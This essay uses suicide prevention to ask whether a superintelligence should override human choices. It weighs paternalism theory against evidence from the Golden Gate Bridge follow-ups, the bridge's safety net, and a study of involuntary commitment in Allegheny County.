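# Suicide Prevention as a Test of Whether a Superintelligence Should Respect Human Choices

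## Why suicide tests whether a superintelligence should defer

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human judgment in nearly every field. If such a system existed and could prevent suicides, it could either intervene or defer to a person who has decided to die. Doctors, judges, legislators and the companies that run chatbots have had to answer smaller versions of the same question. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can get help now. People in the United States can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline at any hour, and people elsewhere can contact a doctor, the emergency services or a local crisis line.

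More than 720,000 people die by suicide every year, according to *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026*, a World Health Organization (WHO) campaign page. WHO estimated 727,000 deaths for 2021, the last year its estimates cover according to its data page, *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. IHME, a health-statistics institute in Seattle, estimates that 519,000 men and 227,000 women died by suicide that year, about 19,000 more than WHO's total. WHO also reports indications that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others attempt it. If that ratio is roughly right, a system that intervened in every attempt would override the choices of about twenty people who would have survived anyway for each life it saved.

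### Why the case is hard

Most choices that a wiser adviser might want to overrule can be corrected later, as when someone leaves the wrong job. But death is irreversible, and every other good depends on being alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* describes how defenders of intervention argue from this difference. A bystander who wrongly stops someone who has thought the matter through only delays them, while one who wrongly stands aside lets a confused person die. When bystanders can't tell which kind of person they are facing, the argument goes, they should err on the side of life. This is a strong argument for a short delay. It weakens as the delay grows and doesn't by itself support a permanent ban, because someone who is stopped permanently loses the decision itself.

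People also tend to make this choice when they are in a poor state to make it. The impulse is often brief, and many suicidal people hesitate or hope that someone will step in. A follow-up of people who were stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge gives some evidence on how often the wish passes. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that depression could distort a person's sense of probabilities and make them focus on present suffering at the expense of future goods. But some critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that psychiatry has come to treat the wish to die as itself a sign of disorder. If they are right, the finding that most suicidal people are ill is partly a matter of definition, and a test of sound mind that used that definition would fail everyone who wanted to die.

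The choice also mainly concerns the chooser's own life. A suicide can devastate a family and leave dependants without support, but those harms differ greatly from case to case, and anyone who appeals to them must also count the harm of making a person live on in pain. At most, harms to others make suicide wrong only in some cases. So preventing harm to others, the easiest ground for overruling somebody, only partly justifies intervening. The rest of the justification has to be that the system knows better than the person what is good for him.

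AI researchers face this problem when they decide what a system should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several options, including a person's instructions, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, and her objective interests. Using informed preferences removes many errors, but Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that a fully informed person who reasons well could still have any aim, including harming herself. He argues that a system that served her interests would not assist in self-harm.

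That is less conclusive than it seems. Gabriel lists autonomy among the goods that make up well-being, so a system devoted to her interests would still have to decide how much making the final decision herself is worth to her. Also, refusing to assist a suicide does not yet involve doing anything to prevent it.

### Mill's bridge and the main terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills (quoted in a reference entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala on the Alignment Forum). A program would qualify if it gave better medical, legal and marital advice than any living expert and did as well at everything else, but not if it only beat everyone at chess.

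Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders rather than, say, to save hospitals money.

The standard illustration of when such interference might be acceptable comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, Mill thought only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. The exceptions are a child, someone delirious, and someone in a state of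 "excitement or absorption" that rules out proper reflection.

The man in Mill's example wants to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* also considers a man who may not, and uses the case to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only when the choice may not be voluntary, for example because it is uninformed, impulsive or distorted by illness. A soft paternalist stops the man long enough to learn whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and lets him cross if he does and has freely chosen to die. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary, so a hard paternalist may still keep him off the bridge.

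Soft paternalism permits more intervention than it first appears to, because Mill's exception for agitated states covers many people in a suicidal crisis. But Mill allows force only when there is no time to talk, and a system that saw the man coming from a long way off would usually have time.

Mistakes about facts also differ from mistakes about values. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but leaves his seatbelt off, forcing him to wear it serves his own goal. A motorcyclist who would truly rather feel the wind in her hair than be safe has made no factual error. A superintelligence would know more facts than the person it was dealing with, but it is much less clear that it would know better than that person what their life is worth to them. Hard paternalism usually depends on this second claim as well.

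Soft paternalists need a test of whether a choice is the person's own. One test is decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A patient who can explain in her own words what will happen if she refuses an operation, and why she refuses it, has capacity for that decision even if she cannot manage her bank account. Mental illness does not by itself remove capacity.

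Another test is whether the person has a settled wish to die, meaning one that stays stable over time and survives information, help and reflection. Someone who first speaks of dying in the week after a bereavement does not have a settled wish, but someone who has said the same for years, through treatment and long talks with family, may. The tests can give different results because a person with full capacity can feel quite differently a few days later.

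Assisted dying means lawful help to die, whether the patient or a clinician performs the final act. For example, a doctor might help a terminally ill patient die at her own request. The term is disputed. Advocacy and professional groups have largely replaced "assisted suicide" with it, presumably because the older term loses them public support, although the acts have much in common with other suicides.

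### Three rules a superintelligence might follow

A system with the power to prevent suicide could adopt a rule of never allowing it, which would be hard paternalism in its strongest form. Under involuntary commitment, psychiatric hospitals detain patients without their consent. This comes close to such a rule in places such as Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as does a barrier on the Golden Gate Bridge, though the detention is temporary and the barrier covers only one bridge. The companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude can only prevent them from assisting a suicide, since a chatbot cannot physically restrain anyone. If medicine ever learns to postpone death indefinitely, refusing the next round of treatment would look much like a choice to die, and the system would have to decide whether to forbid that too.

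A more permissive rule allows suicide only when the person's situation is bad enough. Assisted-dying laws mostly work this way. Oregon's law covers people with six months to live, and the laws of the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada extend to some people with incurable suffering who are not close to death. Under this rule the person's wish is not enough on its own, because somebody else has to agree that the circumstances justify it.

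The third possibility is to allow suicide only when the wish is fixed and stable, whatever the circumstances. Germany's right to a self-chosen death comes closest to this rule, which is a form of soft paternalism with a long waiting period. The system would examine how the person came to the wish and how long it has lasted, without comparing her misery with anyone else's. The Dutch Brongersma case shows where the two permissive rules differ, since it concerned a man who no longer wanted to live but had no serious illness. It became a focus of the debate over whether suicide can be rational.

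The three rules also require different knowledge. To judge whether a person's situation is bad enough, a system needs a prognosis and some measure of suffering. To judge whether a wish to die is settled, it needs to track the person's thinking over months or years. A rule that never allows suicide requires neither, so it is the easiest of the three to write down and the most tempting for a designer worried about error.

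### From offering help to changing a mind

A rule about when to allow suicide leaves open what the system may do when it objects. The possible responses, from the least forceful to the most, are these:

1. Offering help, such as treatment, company or money, which the person is free to refuse.
2. Persuading, by pleading or by arguing that life is still worth living.
3. Delaying, for instance by holding someone back briefly to find out what state of mind they are in.
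4. Restraining, as a locked ward does for as long as it stays locked.
5. Changing the person's mind directly, by altering the brain or the emotions so that the wish disappears without the person having found any reason to give it up.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, help and persuasion need little justification because they affect a suicidal person's conduct only through her own reasoning. Stronger measures need more justification, and their force should be in proportion to how serious her intention to die appears.

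One argument for delay appeals to what people would agree to beforehand. Everyone knows they could become depressed, so everyone has reason to accept a short intervention to find out whether they are ill and, if they are, try to cure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a contractualist case for paternalism. It is a good argument for a delay of a few days or weeks, but it is hard to see people agreeing to permanent restraint on the same grounds, since the short intervention would already have shown whether they were ill.

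Defenders of intervention often appeal to retrospective endorsement, a person's later judgment that it was right to override their earlier choice. That judgment is very weak evidence when the intervention produced it by directly changing the person's mind, a problem that restraint does not raise. Treatment that the person accepts counts as offering help, even if it lifts their mood. The problem arises when an intervention changes their mind without their consent. Ethicists have already debated one such proposal, adding a mood stabiliser to public drinking water to reduce suicide.

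The line between nudging and persuasion is also blurred. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "nudges" to mean changes in how a choice is presented that don't forbid any option. He counts both reminders and subliminal messages as nudges, although only reminders give a person something to think about.

Besides these five responses, a system could refuse to assist, which the language of rights helps distinguish from prevention. A right of non-interference obliges others to stand aside, while a claim right obliges them to help. A person could have only the first, in which case a system would wrong her by locking her door to stop her, but not by declining to help her die. Some philosophers argue that if concern for a person's good justifies preventing a suicide that goes against her interests, it also justifies assisting one that serves them. Critics answer that permitting assistance invites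 pressure on old, disabled or marginalised people. The distinction between refusal and prevention would weaken if one system came to run most of the services on which people depend, because its refusal could then have the same effect as a prohibition.

### Four human limits

Human practices in suicide prevention developed among people with limited abilities, and four of their limits might not apply to a superintelligence.

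A doctor or a friend cannot confidently predict whether a particular suicidal person, if she lives, will be glad of it in five years. The case for erring on the side of life rests largely on that uncertainty, as does the opposing argument that nobody is entitled to promise her that things will improve.

Doctors' treatments are weak. When doctors call a patient's suffering irremediable, they are judging by what medicine can do at the time. This limit is separate from the failure to reach people at all. Dawn's *More than one in every 100 deaths globally is due to suicide* reports a WHO finding that only nine per cent of people with depression get treatment, which measures access to treatment rather than how well it works.

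Human persuasion also has limits. People can plead with someone they love for years and fail, so it can make sense to say that someone's wish has survived every argument. If a system could talk anyone out of anything, no wish would survive its arguments, and we could no longer learn anything about a person by testing whether their wish survives argument.

Finally, their oversight is incomplete. Of the 183 countries for which WHO made estimates for 2021, only 86 had death records good enough to use directly, and the other 97 account for about 61% of the world's suicides. A government cannot foresee these deaths if it cannot even count them afterwards. Even well-run hospitals discharge their patients, so human prevention is nearly always temporary, whatever principle people give for it. Some of the freedom people now have over their own deaths exists only because nobody has been able to take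 it away.

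## What happened to people stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge

The argument for briefly stopping a suicidal person assumes that the wish to die often passes. Some of the best-known evidence on this comes from San Francisco, where about 30 people a year died by suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge before it had a barrier. For decades the bridge's board turned down proposals for one, citing its cost or appearance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Gate Bridge's new suicide barrier works* (2026), one supervisor argued in the 1950s that people would kill themselves anyway, in which case a barrier would only change where they did it.

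### Seiden's follow-up of 515 people

Richard Seiden, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that claim in *Where Are They Now?* (1978). He followed up 515 people who had been restrained while trying to end their lives at the bridge between 1937 and 1971. If the supervisor had been right, most of them would have gone on to die by suicide somewhere else. Branch reports in the New York Times article *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* that 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The Los Angeles Times puts the share at about 90%. If the 94% figure is right, about 31 people had died in some other way. A few of those deaths may have been accidents, so at most 6% of the group were known to have died by suicide.

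Seiden could follow someone stopped in 1937 for about forty years, but someone stopped in 1971 for seven at most, and some of the later group may have died by suicide after he stopped counting. He may also have missed deaths among people who had travelled to the bridge from other states or countries. Both problems would make the result look better than it was, but neither is likely to be nearly large enough to make the supervisor's claim true.

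It is much less clear whether the result extends to people whom nobody stopped. A patrol officer or passer-by can usually intervene only if the person hesitates, and people who hesitate are probably less determined than people who don't. Officials had recorded 625 suicides at the bridge by April 1978, and Seiden's sample can have included only the few of those people who had been stopped once and later came back. Perhaps many of the others would also have recovered if someone had reached them in time, but the 94% figure can't establish that. Seiden also followed 184 people whom a city hospital had treated after attempts elsewhere in 1956 and 1957, but they had survived too, so their outcomes can't show whether the people who died at the bridge would have recovered.

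The study measures how people fare after a rescue and everything that follows it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. Someone restrained the 515 people, according to Seiden, or persuaded them, according to Branch, and some of them presumably then received treatment or more attention from their families.

### Deaths in the years after an attempt

Studies of people who survived an attempt cover far more cases. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 41 of them and estimated that 2.8% of people died by suicide within a year of the attempt, 5.6% within five years and 7.4% within ten, although the rates varied widely with age and psychiatric diagnosis. So more than nine in ten had not died by suicide a decade later, which is close to what Seiden found at the bridge.

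Going by these numbers, the risk falls steeply after the first year, to an average of about 0.7% a year over the next four years and a little under 0.4% a year over the five after that. But even the lowest of these yearly risks is roughly forty times the global average, which was about 9 suicides per 100,000 people based on WHO's estimate for 2021.

A ten-year follow-up can also miss later suicides. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* (Suominen et al., 2004) traced 98 of 100 consecutive patients admitted to a Helsinki hospital after a suicide attempt in 1963. By the end of 2000, 54 of the 98 had died, 35 of them from natural causes and 13 by suicide. Eight of the 13 suicides came at least 15 years after the original attempt. Seven of the 27 men and six of the 71 women died by suicide.

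The sample is small, and everyone in it had used the same method. But Finnish authorities investigate every sudden or unexpected death forensically, so the researchers probably missed few suicides. If every accidental and undetermined death were really a suicide, the share would rise from 13% to 19%.

The proportion of people who died by suicide in the Helsinki study was twice what Seiden's figures allow, because the Finnish researchers followed nearly everyone for 37 years and had better records. Their patients had also actually attempted suicide, while some of the people at the bridge might have turned back on their own. The Finnish figure is probably the safer rough guide to lifetime risk after an attempt, and it fits the usual estimate of 10% to 15% that Suominen and colleagues cite.

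A crisis can also return without ending in death. *Risk of suicide attempt repetition after an index attempt* (2023), a review of 110 studies covering 248,829 people, estimated that about one in five made another attempt. All of these follow-ups leave out people who died on a first attempt, and that group may well have included more people with a firm wish to die.

### How quickly the intent to die changes

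If most people survive in the long run, the next question is how long the dangerous period lasts. Researchers distinguish suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan, from suicidal intent, which means aiming to die by one's own act. A person can have suicidal thoughts for years but intend to die for only a few hours.

Simon, Swann and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), interviewed 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived nearly lethal attempts. Asked how much time had passed between the decision and the attempt, 24% said less than five minutes. Another 47% of them said an hour or less, according to Means Matter, a Harvard project on access to the means of suicide. The rest, a little under a third, had waited longer.

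*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) measured from an earlier point, the first current thought of suicide. Of 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, 48% said they had attempted suicide within ten minutes of that thought. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes, and a quarter of the people they studied took more than two hours.

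These reported minutes may be inaccurate. The Innsbruck team interviewed everyone within three days, but they point out that survivors may play down or exaggerate what happened, perhaps without realising it. Explaining a plan to a psychiatrist is also much more embarrassing than explaining an impulse, and people in great distress may misjudge how fast time is passing. Those who died can't be interviewed, and they may have deliberated for longer.

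Two-thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, and the average was 3.4 attempts. For many of them, then, the ten minutes from "first current thought" to attempt covered only the latest episode of a problem that had gone on for years. The interviews suggest that the step from thinking about suicide to acting on it can be very short, even for someone who has thought about it for a long time, but they don't show that half of suicide attempts come out of nowhere.

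The people who act fastest also seem to have lower suicidal intent and to be depressed less often. In Innsbruck, 31% of those who took ten minutes or less scored at or above the median for suicidal intent, compared with 77% of those who took longer. In Houston, 17% of the people who had expected to die had acted within five minutes of deciding, compared with 38% of those who hadn't, but this difference was not statistically significant after Simon and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Half of the 20 people who did not score as depressed had acted within five minutes, compared with a fifth of the 130 who did, and this difference remained significant after the adjustment.

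In these samples, impulse and illness affected partly different people. The depressed patients tended to take longer to act, and the impulsive ones were less often depressed, although most of them still scored as depressed because nearly everyone did. This complicates the case for soft paternalism, because people often speak as if both were at work in everyone in a suicidal crisis. A short delay is an obvious remedy for an impulse, but for a depression that has lasted six months it mainly gives other help time to arrive.

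More than three-quarters of the Innsbruck patients had contact with somebody, usually by telephone, in the short interval between the first thought and the attempt. Of these 63 people, 16 told the other person that they wished to die and another 25 felt they had at least hinted at it. The contacts were mostly partners, relatives and friends, and hardly ever professionals.

Psychologists have tried to get around the problem of memory by sending people short surveys on their phones several times a day. Studies led by Evan Kleiman and by Daniel Coppersmith found that suicidal thoughts rise and fall within hours. Coppersmith's group also found that intent tends to subside sooner than the desire to die. These findings fit the interviews. But the surveys mostly reach people on days when they make no attempt, and someone in an acute crisis may well ignore a phone. Terminally ill patients' wishes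 to die also fluctuate, and some patients withdraw requests for euthanasia, but those changes can take weeks or months.

### Three claims about people who are stopped

Accounts of the Golden Gate study often run together three different claims:

1. The acute crisis passes.
2. The person does not later die by suicide.
3. The person is glad that somebody stopped them.

The Los Angeles Times moves within a few sentences from Seiden's survival figures to describing a day when people "do, in fact, get better". Some surely do get better, but Seiden's figures only show who died.

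The first claim has good support. The interviews and phone surveys both suggest that periods of high intent usually last minutes or hours. If intent had stayed at its peak for months, far more than 3% of survivors would have died within the year. But intent can return, and about one in five people make another attempt.

The second claim is true of a large majority, but about 7% die by suicide within ten years and perhaps 13% over a lifetime. The share was higher among the Finnish men, at 26%, but there were only 27 of them, so the true figure could be a good deal lower or higher.

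The third claim matters most for paternalism, but the follow-ups barely address it. Seiden, Suominen and Demesmaeker all counted deaths. Someone who lives for thirty years after a rescue counts as a survivor whether her life got better, she didn't want to leave her children, or she was afraid to try again. And the eight Helsinki patients who died by suicide 15 years or more after their first attempt may have been glad of many of those years. So neither a long survival nor a later suicide proves whether someone welcomed the rescue.

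The limited evidence on this point comes from individuals. Ken Baldwin, who survived a fall from the bridge in 1985, told the journalist Tad Friend that he instantly realised that "everything in my life that I'd thought was unfixable was totally fixable", except for what he had just done. His account is stronger evidence than a single case usually is, because he changed his mind before any doctor had treated him or anyone had argued with him, so no intervention could have produced the change. Still, survivors who regret having survived are probably less likely to give interviews. Rosen's *Suicide Survivors* covers seven of the ten people then known to have survived falls from the Golden Gate and a neighbouring bridge. All seven described a spiritual change, but that doesn't quite settle whether someone should have stopped them, and seven people are too few to show how common gratitude is.

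To learn whether people were glad to have been stopped, researchers would need to ask all of them, perhaps after one year and again after ten, and report how many refused to answer. Researchers have asked psychiatric patients similar questions about being detained, but detention is a much greater imposition than being stopped at a bridge. For now, it seems likely that many people stopped at the bridge were later glad of it, but the 94% figure does not measure how many were.

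The people whose wish to die persists are just as hard to count. They aren't necessarily the 13% in Helsinki, because a suicide twenty years after an attempt could come from a wish that never went away or from a new crisis after two decades of ordinary life, and a death certificate doesn't show which. Other people may want to die for years without ever acting on it, and the figures don't include them. Besides the many patients who acted within ten minutes, the Innsbruck interviews found a smaller cluster who had been thinking about suicide for at least a day, but a wish that has lasted a day or even a month is still far from settled.

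### The safety net

Public-health researchers call measures that make a way of dying harder to reach, without treating anyone, "restricting access to means." The bridge got such a measure after a campaign that bereaved families began in 2006. A steel net has run the full length of the span since 1 January 2024 and cost about $224 million, according to *Suicide Deterrent Net*, a page by the Golden Gate Bridge District, the public body that runs the bridge.

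Eight people died by suicide at the bridge in 2024 and four in 2025, none of them between June and December. Branch reports one more suicide early in 2026. Deaths had already fallen to 14 in 2023, during construction, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *January 2024 Update on the Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent System* (2024).

*Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly deaths before, during and after the net was installed. The rate fell from 2.48 a month before August 2018 to 1.83 during construction and 0.67 in 2024, a drop of 73% overall. Because there were only eight deaths in 2024, the plausible range for that drop was wide, from 46% to 87%. The second year's count was 87% below the old average, so the first year's drop was probably not due to chance. Nets elsewhere have had a similar effect.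 *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, a Swiss national survey, found that they reduced suicides at the sites by 77%. Incomplete barriers are less reliable. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* examined them on four bridges and found a significant fall in suicides on only two.

It is less clear whether fewer people now come to the bridge in a crisis. Staff and volunteers stopped 132 people in 2024 and 94 in 2025, and Branch describes the 2025 figure as about half the average before the net. But Shin and colleagues counted an average of about 99 interventions a year from 2000 to mid-2018 and about 173 a year during construction, so the 2025 figure is far below the construction average but only slightly below the earlier one. The count also depends on how many staff are watching and how alert they are.

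Shin and colleagues could not test the 1950s supervisor's objection either, because their data covered only the bridge, not deaths in other places or by other methods. Evidence from elsewhere is mostly against him. In Washington DC, suicides at the Ellington Bridge fell from 3.7 a year to 0.2 after the city installed a fence in 1986, according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review. At the nearby Taft Bridge they rose only from 1.7 a year to 2.0, so it seems that very few people simply went to the next bridge. The average for the whole city fell from 76.4 a year to 71.6, which is about what one would expect if the fence had prevented the deaths outright. But chance alone could easily produce a difference of five deaths a year between two such averages.

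Dwyer and colleagues' *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (2023) had better data. It used a register of all suicides in the Australian state of Victoria to examine a barrier on Melbourne's West Gate Bridge. After the barrier was completed, suicides by the same method at all locations were 65% lower than expected, which is strong evidence that people did not just go to another high place. The size of the effect is less certain, because the expected number allows for the previous trend. These deaths fell only from 4.6% to 3.6% of all suicides in the state, so much of the 65% is presumably a projected rise that never happened.

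The remaining possibility is that people stopped at the bridge switch to another method, which data from a single bridge can hardly test. Before the net was finished, a psychiatrist writing in MDedge's *Suicide barriers on the Golden Gate Bridge* supported the net as a symbol but doubted that it would save lives overall. Deaths of this kind make up only 1% to 2% of American suicides, so even a complete success would barely show in national or regional statistics. The same article accepts that total suicides fell when Asian countries restricted the most dangerous pesticides and when Switzerland and Israel restricted access to guns. Those methods were common enough for the change to show in the total. These declines are the best reason to think that many people deterred by a barrier don't go on to die by another method, though the article notes that they are correlations.

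The bridge had 48 fewer deaths in two years than its old average would predict. If none of the people stopped there killed themselves elsewhere, the net has cost about $4.7 million per life saved, and that figure will fall each year it stands. Critics wanted the money spent on mental-health services instead, but nobody can say how many lives that would have saved. In September 2026 two US senators, Alex Padilla and Thom Tillis, proposed federal grants for similar barriers. Maxwell (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*, reports that their bill would also pay for research into which measures work best.

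Seiden's study and the net concern overlapping but different groups, though they are often cited together as if the study explained the net's success. Seiden followed people whom someone had reached in time. The net also affects people who would have acted before anyone got to them, and no one knows whether they fare as well afterwards. This is hard to find out, because a person who sees the net and goes home leaves no record.

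### Delay without detention or judgment

In Mill's example, the bystander has to guess whether the man knows the bridge is unsafe. A patrol officer at the Golden Gate has a similar problem, because she must decide who looks suicidal and what to say to them. A barrier doesn't require anyone to make that guess, ask people their reasons, or hold them on a ward.

Systems that pick people out work differently. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*, studied a South Korean bridge whose operators first installed automated video detection and later a physical barrier. Detection more than doubled the rate of intervention but didn't significantly change the number of deaths. The study included only 35 deaths, so it could have missed a modest effect. California's transport department plans to add both a barrier and AI-powered cameras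 that look for "unusual activity" to a bridge in San Diego, according to Torres Rodríguez (2026) in *California's Solution to Its Deadliest Bridge*. The cameras will sometimes flag a person who has only stopped to look at the water, and someone will have to decide how to respond.

How long a barrier delays someone also depends on the person. Someone whose crisis lasts an hour may never come back after it passes, while someone who has wanted to die for years and has thought it through loses access to one place and is otherwise as free as before. A barrier therefore protects impulsive people much more than it obstructs determined ones, and nobody has to work out who is who. It is hard to think of a milder form of paternalism that demonstrably prevents deaths.

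The barrier is mild because it covers only one bridge. If a superintelligence put an equivalent obstacle in front of every means of suicide, it would still not detain anyone or question their reasons, but the delay would never end, so in practice it would be following the rule of never allowing suicide.

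## Involuntary commitment in Allegheny County

Involuntary commitment, unlike a bridge barrier, which delays everyone, requires a doctor in an emergency department to judge whether a particular person is dangerous. The doctor can then detain that person for days. American hospitals detain people this way about 1.2 million times a year, according to an estimate cited in *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). The paper uses records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, to test whether detention achieves the law's purpose.

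### How an evaluation becomes a detention

The usual legal test for involuntary commitment is danger. Under Section 302 of Pennsylvania's Mental Health Procedures Act, hospitals can detain someone who, because of mental illness, poses a "clear and present danger" to herself or others. The dangerous behaviour must have happened within the past 30 days, according to PublicSource's *Amanda, I'm so sorry. The cops are here*. In Allegheny County DHS's *Involuntary Commitment Petitions in Allegheny County* (2015), danger to self also includes being unable to meet one's own needs for food or medical care. The county records four grounds for a petition, none of which is about decision-making capacity: a suicide attempt, self-mutilation, inability to care for oneself and danger to others.

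Other countries use different criteria for commitment. In Sweden, doctors may detain a patient who has a severe mental disorder and an indispensable need for psychiatric care, and who refuses that care or can't consent to it. They consider the risk of harm, but the law doesn't require such a risk for detention, according to Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues in *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*.

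Suppose a mother in Pittsburgh hears her adult son say that he is going to kill himself. She calls a county hotline, where an official decides whether her report is serious enough. If the official approves the call, as happens 84% of the time, police take the son to an emergency department. (Police officers and doctors can also start the process without a call.) A doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, must examine him within two hours of his arrival. If the doctor finds him dangerous after talking to him and his mother, a hospital can hold him for up to five days on that judgment alone. According to the study's companion *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, staff can also medicate him without his consent.

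To keep him longer, the doctors on the ward must ask a court. The hearing usually takes place about three days after the first decision, and the magistrate can add 20 days. Further extensions of 90 or 180 days are possible but rare.

Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first evaluations between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors released 22% of the people evaluated, held about half for five days or less, and held about 29% for longer with a magistrate's approval. So once someone has requested an evaluation and an official has approved it, detention is by far the most likely result.

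### A natural experiment with doctors

Doctors presumably detain the people who worry them most, so we can't learn much about the effect of detention by simply comparing detained patients with released ones. In Allegheny, such a comparison shows no significant difference in later deaths or violent-crime charges. Detention might do nothing, it might help very sick people just enough to bring their outcomes level with those of released patients, or it might help some patients and harm others.

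A randomised trial would settle this, but detaining people at random would be unethical. Emergency departments, however, assign patients to doctors in a way that is fairly close to random. When a doctor finishes with one patient, she takes the most urgent patient waiting, and if two are equally urgent, the one who has waited longer. Which doctor examines a patient therefore depends mostly on who is free.

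The doctors also differ in how often they detain the people they examine, from 64% of the time at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th. Of the 424 doctors in the sample, 46 detained everyone they examined.

In a simplified example of the method, chance alone assigns 1,000 patients to lenient doctors and another 1,000 to strict ones. The lenient doctors detain 640 people and the strict ones detain 930. Since the two groups started out alike, any later difference in deaths should come from the extra 290 detentions. If the strict doctors' patients have three more deaths, the estimated increase in the risk of death is 3/290, or about one percentage point, for each person whom a strict doctor detained and a lenient one would have released.

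The actual study replaces the two groups with a continuous scale of strictness. For each patient, Emanuel and colleagues scored the doctor on her other cases, and they compared only patients who came to the same hospital at similar times. Moving from the lenient end of the scale to the strict end raised the chance of detention by 83 percentage points and the chance of death by suicide or overdose by 0.8 points. Dividing 0.8 by 0.83 puts the estimated effect of detention at about 1.0 point. The researchers excluded repeat patients because hospitals sometimes send them back to the same doctor, and anyone under 18 or over 64 because relatives and carers often influence decisions about them.

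### Who the judgment-call patients are

The 290 people in the example are "judgment calls", meaning patients whom some doctors would detain and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% of the people evaluated belong to this group. Nobody can tell whether a particular patient belongs to it, because only one doctor decides each case, but the researchers can describe the group statistically. Its members were more likely than evaluated people overall to be men (about 66% versus 55%), to have visited an emergency department before (half versus 30%), and to have been reported by a relative (63% versus 49%). They were somewhat less likely to have a diagnosis of serious mental illness.

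A reported suicide attempt was a stated concern for about 59% of the judgment-call group and 51% of the whole sample. It was more common among the people doctors released (60%) than among those they detained (48%), so doctors did not treat a reported attempt as enough by itself to detain someone.

The study cannot measure the effect of detention in clear-cut cases. Suppose a man has just tried to kill himself and tells the doctor that he will try again tonight. If every doctor in the county would detain him, no one like him is released, so there is nobody to compare him with. Detention could save most such people and the study would not detect it. Nor can the study measure how detention would affect people whom every doctor would release. The companion FAQ warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good.

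Which patients count as judgment calls also depends on local habits. Allegheny's doctors detain an unusually large share of the people they examine, perhaps partly because of a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. The gunman was a man whom doctors had previously committed, and the attack left two people dead and seven hurt. Doctors elsewhere may readily send home a patient who would be borderline in Allegheny. Where doctors detain fewer people, the borderline patients would probably be sicker and might well benefit from being detained.

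### More deaths and more charges

For judgment-call patients, the estimated effect of detention was the opposite of the law's purpose. The table shows outcomes within three months of the evaluation. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within three months | With release | With detention | Range for the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
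| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.2 to 1.8 points |
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% | 0.4 to 4.8 points |

Both risks nearly doubled, although the true increases could be quite small or considerably larger. Even if the figures are exactly right, about 98 in 100 detained patients and 99 in 100 released patients in this group did not die by suicide or overdose in those months.

The category "suicide or overdose" includes accidental overdoses, so the extra deaths were not necessarily suicides. Emanuel and colleagues found little support for the explanation that patients died because they lost their tolerance for a drug while in hospital. The extra deaths built up over several months instead of clustering just after release, and the increase was statistically significant among people without a diagnosed substance use disorder. But these findings don't show how many people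 meant to die, which is what matters most for suicide prevention.

The researchers favor the explanation that detention disrupts people's lives. Patients can rarely call their employer first, and they may lose their jobs after several days' unexplained absence. Earnings in the judgment-call group fell by an estimated $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation. The researchers found weaker evidence that more people ended up in homeless shelters, and no sign that detention led to more outpatient care or better use of medication.

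Lost work seems unlikely to explain all of the harm. Among people held for five days or less, the researchers found a significant rise in deaths but no significant drop in earnings. A short detention may do harm in other ways, such as by frightening people, breaking their relationship with whoever made the call, or making them reluctant to ask for help next time. The study can't separate these possible causes.

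The blogger Freddie deBoer rejects the result in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, arguing that detained patients were more severely ill than released ones, that the design cannot correct for this, and that deaths and violent crimes are too rare in the data to support the conclusions. The severity objection would be decisive if the study simply compared detained patients with released ones, but it compares the patients of strict doctors with those of lenient doctors. Emanuel and colleagues found that patients' recorded traits did not significantly predict which kind of doctor they saw, though the same traits did predict whether doctors detained them. An unrecorded difference between patients could still bias the result, but only if it affected which doctor was free.

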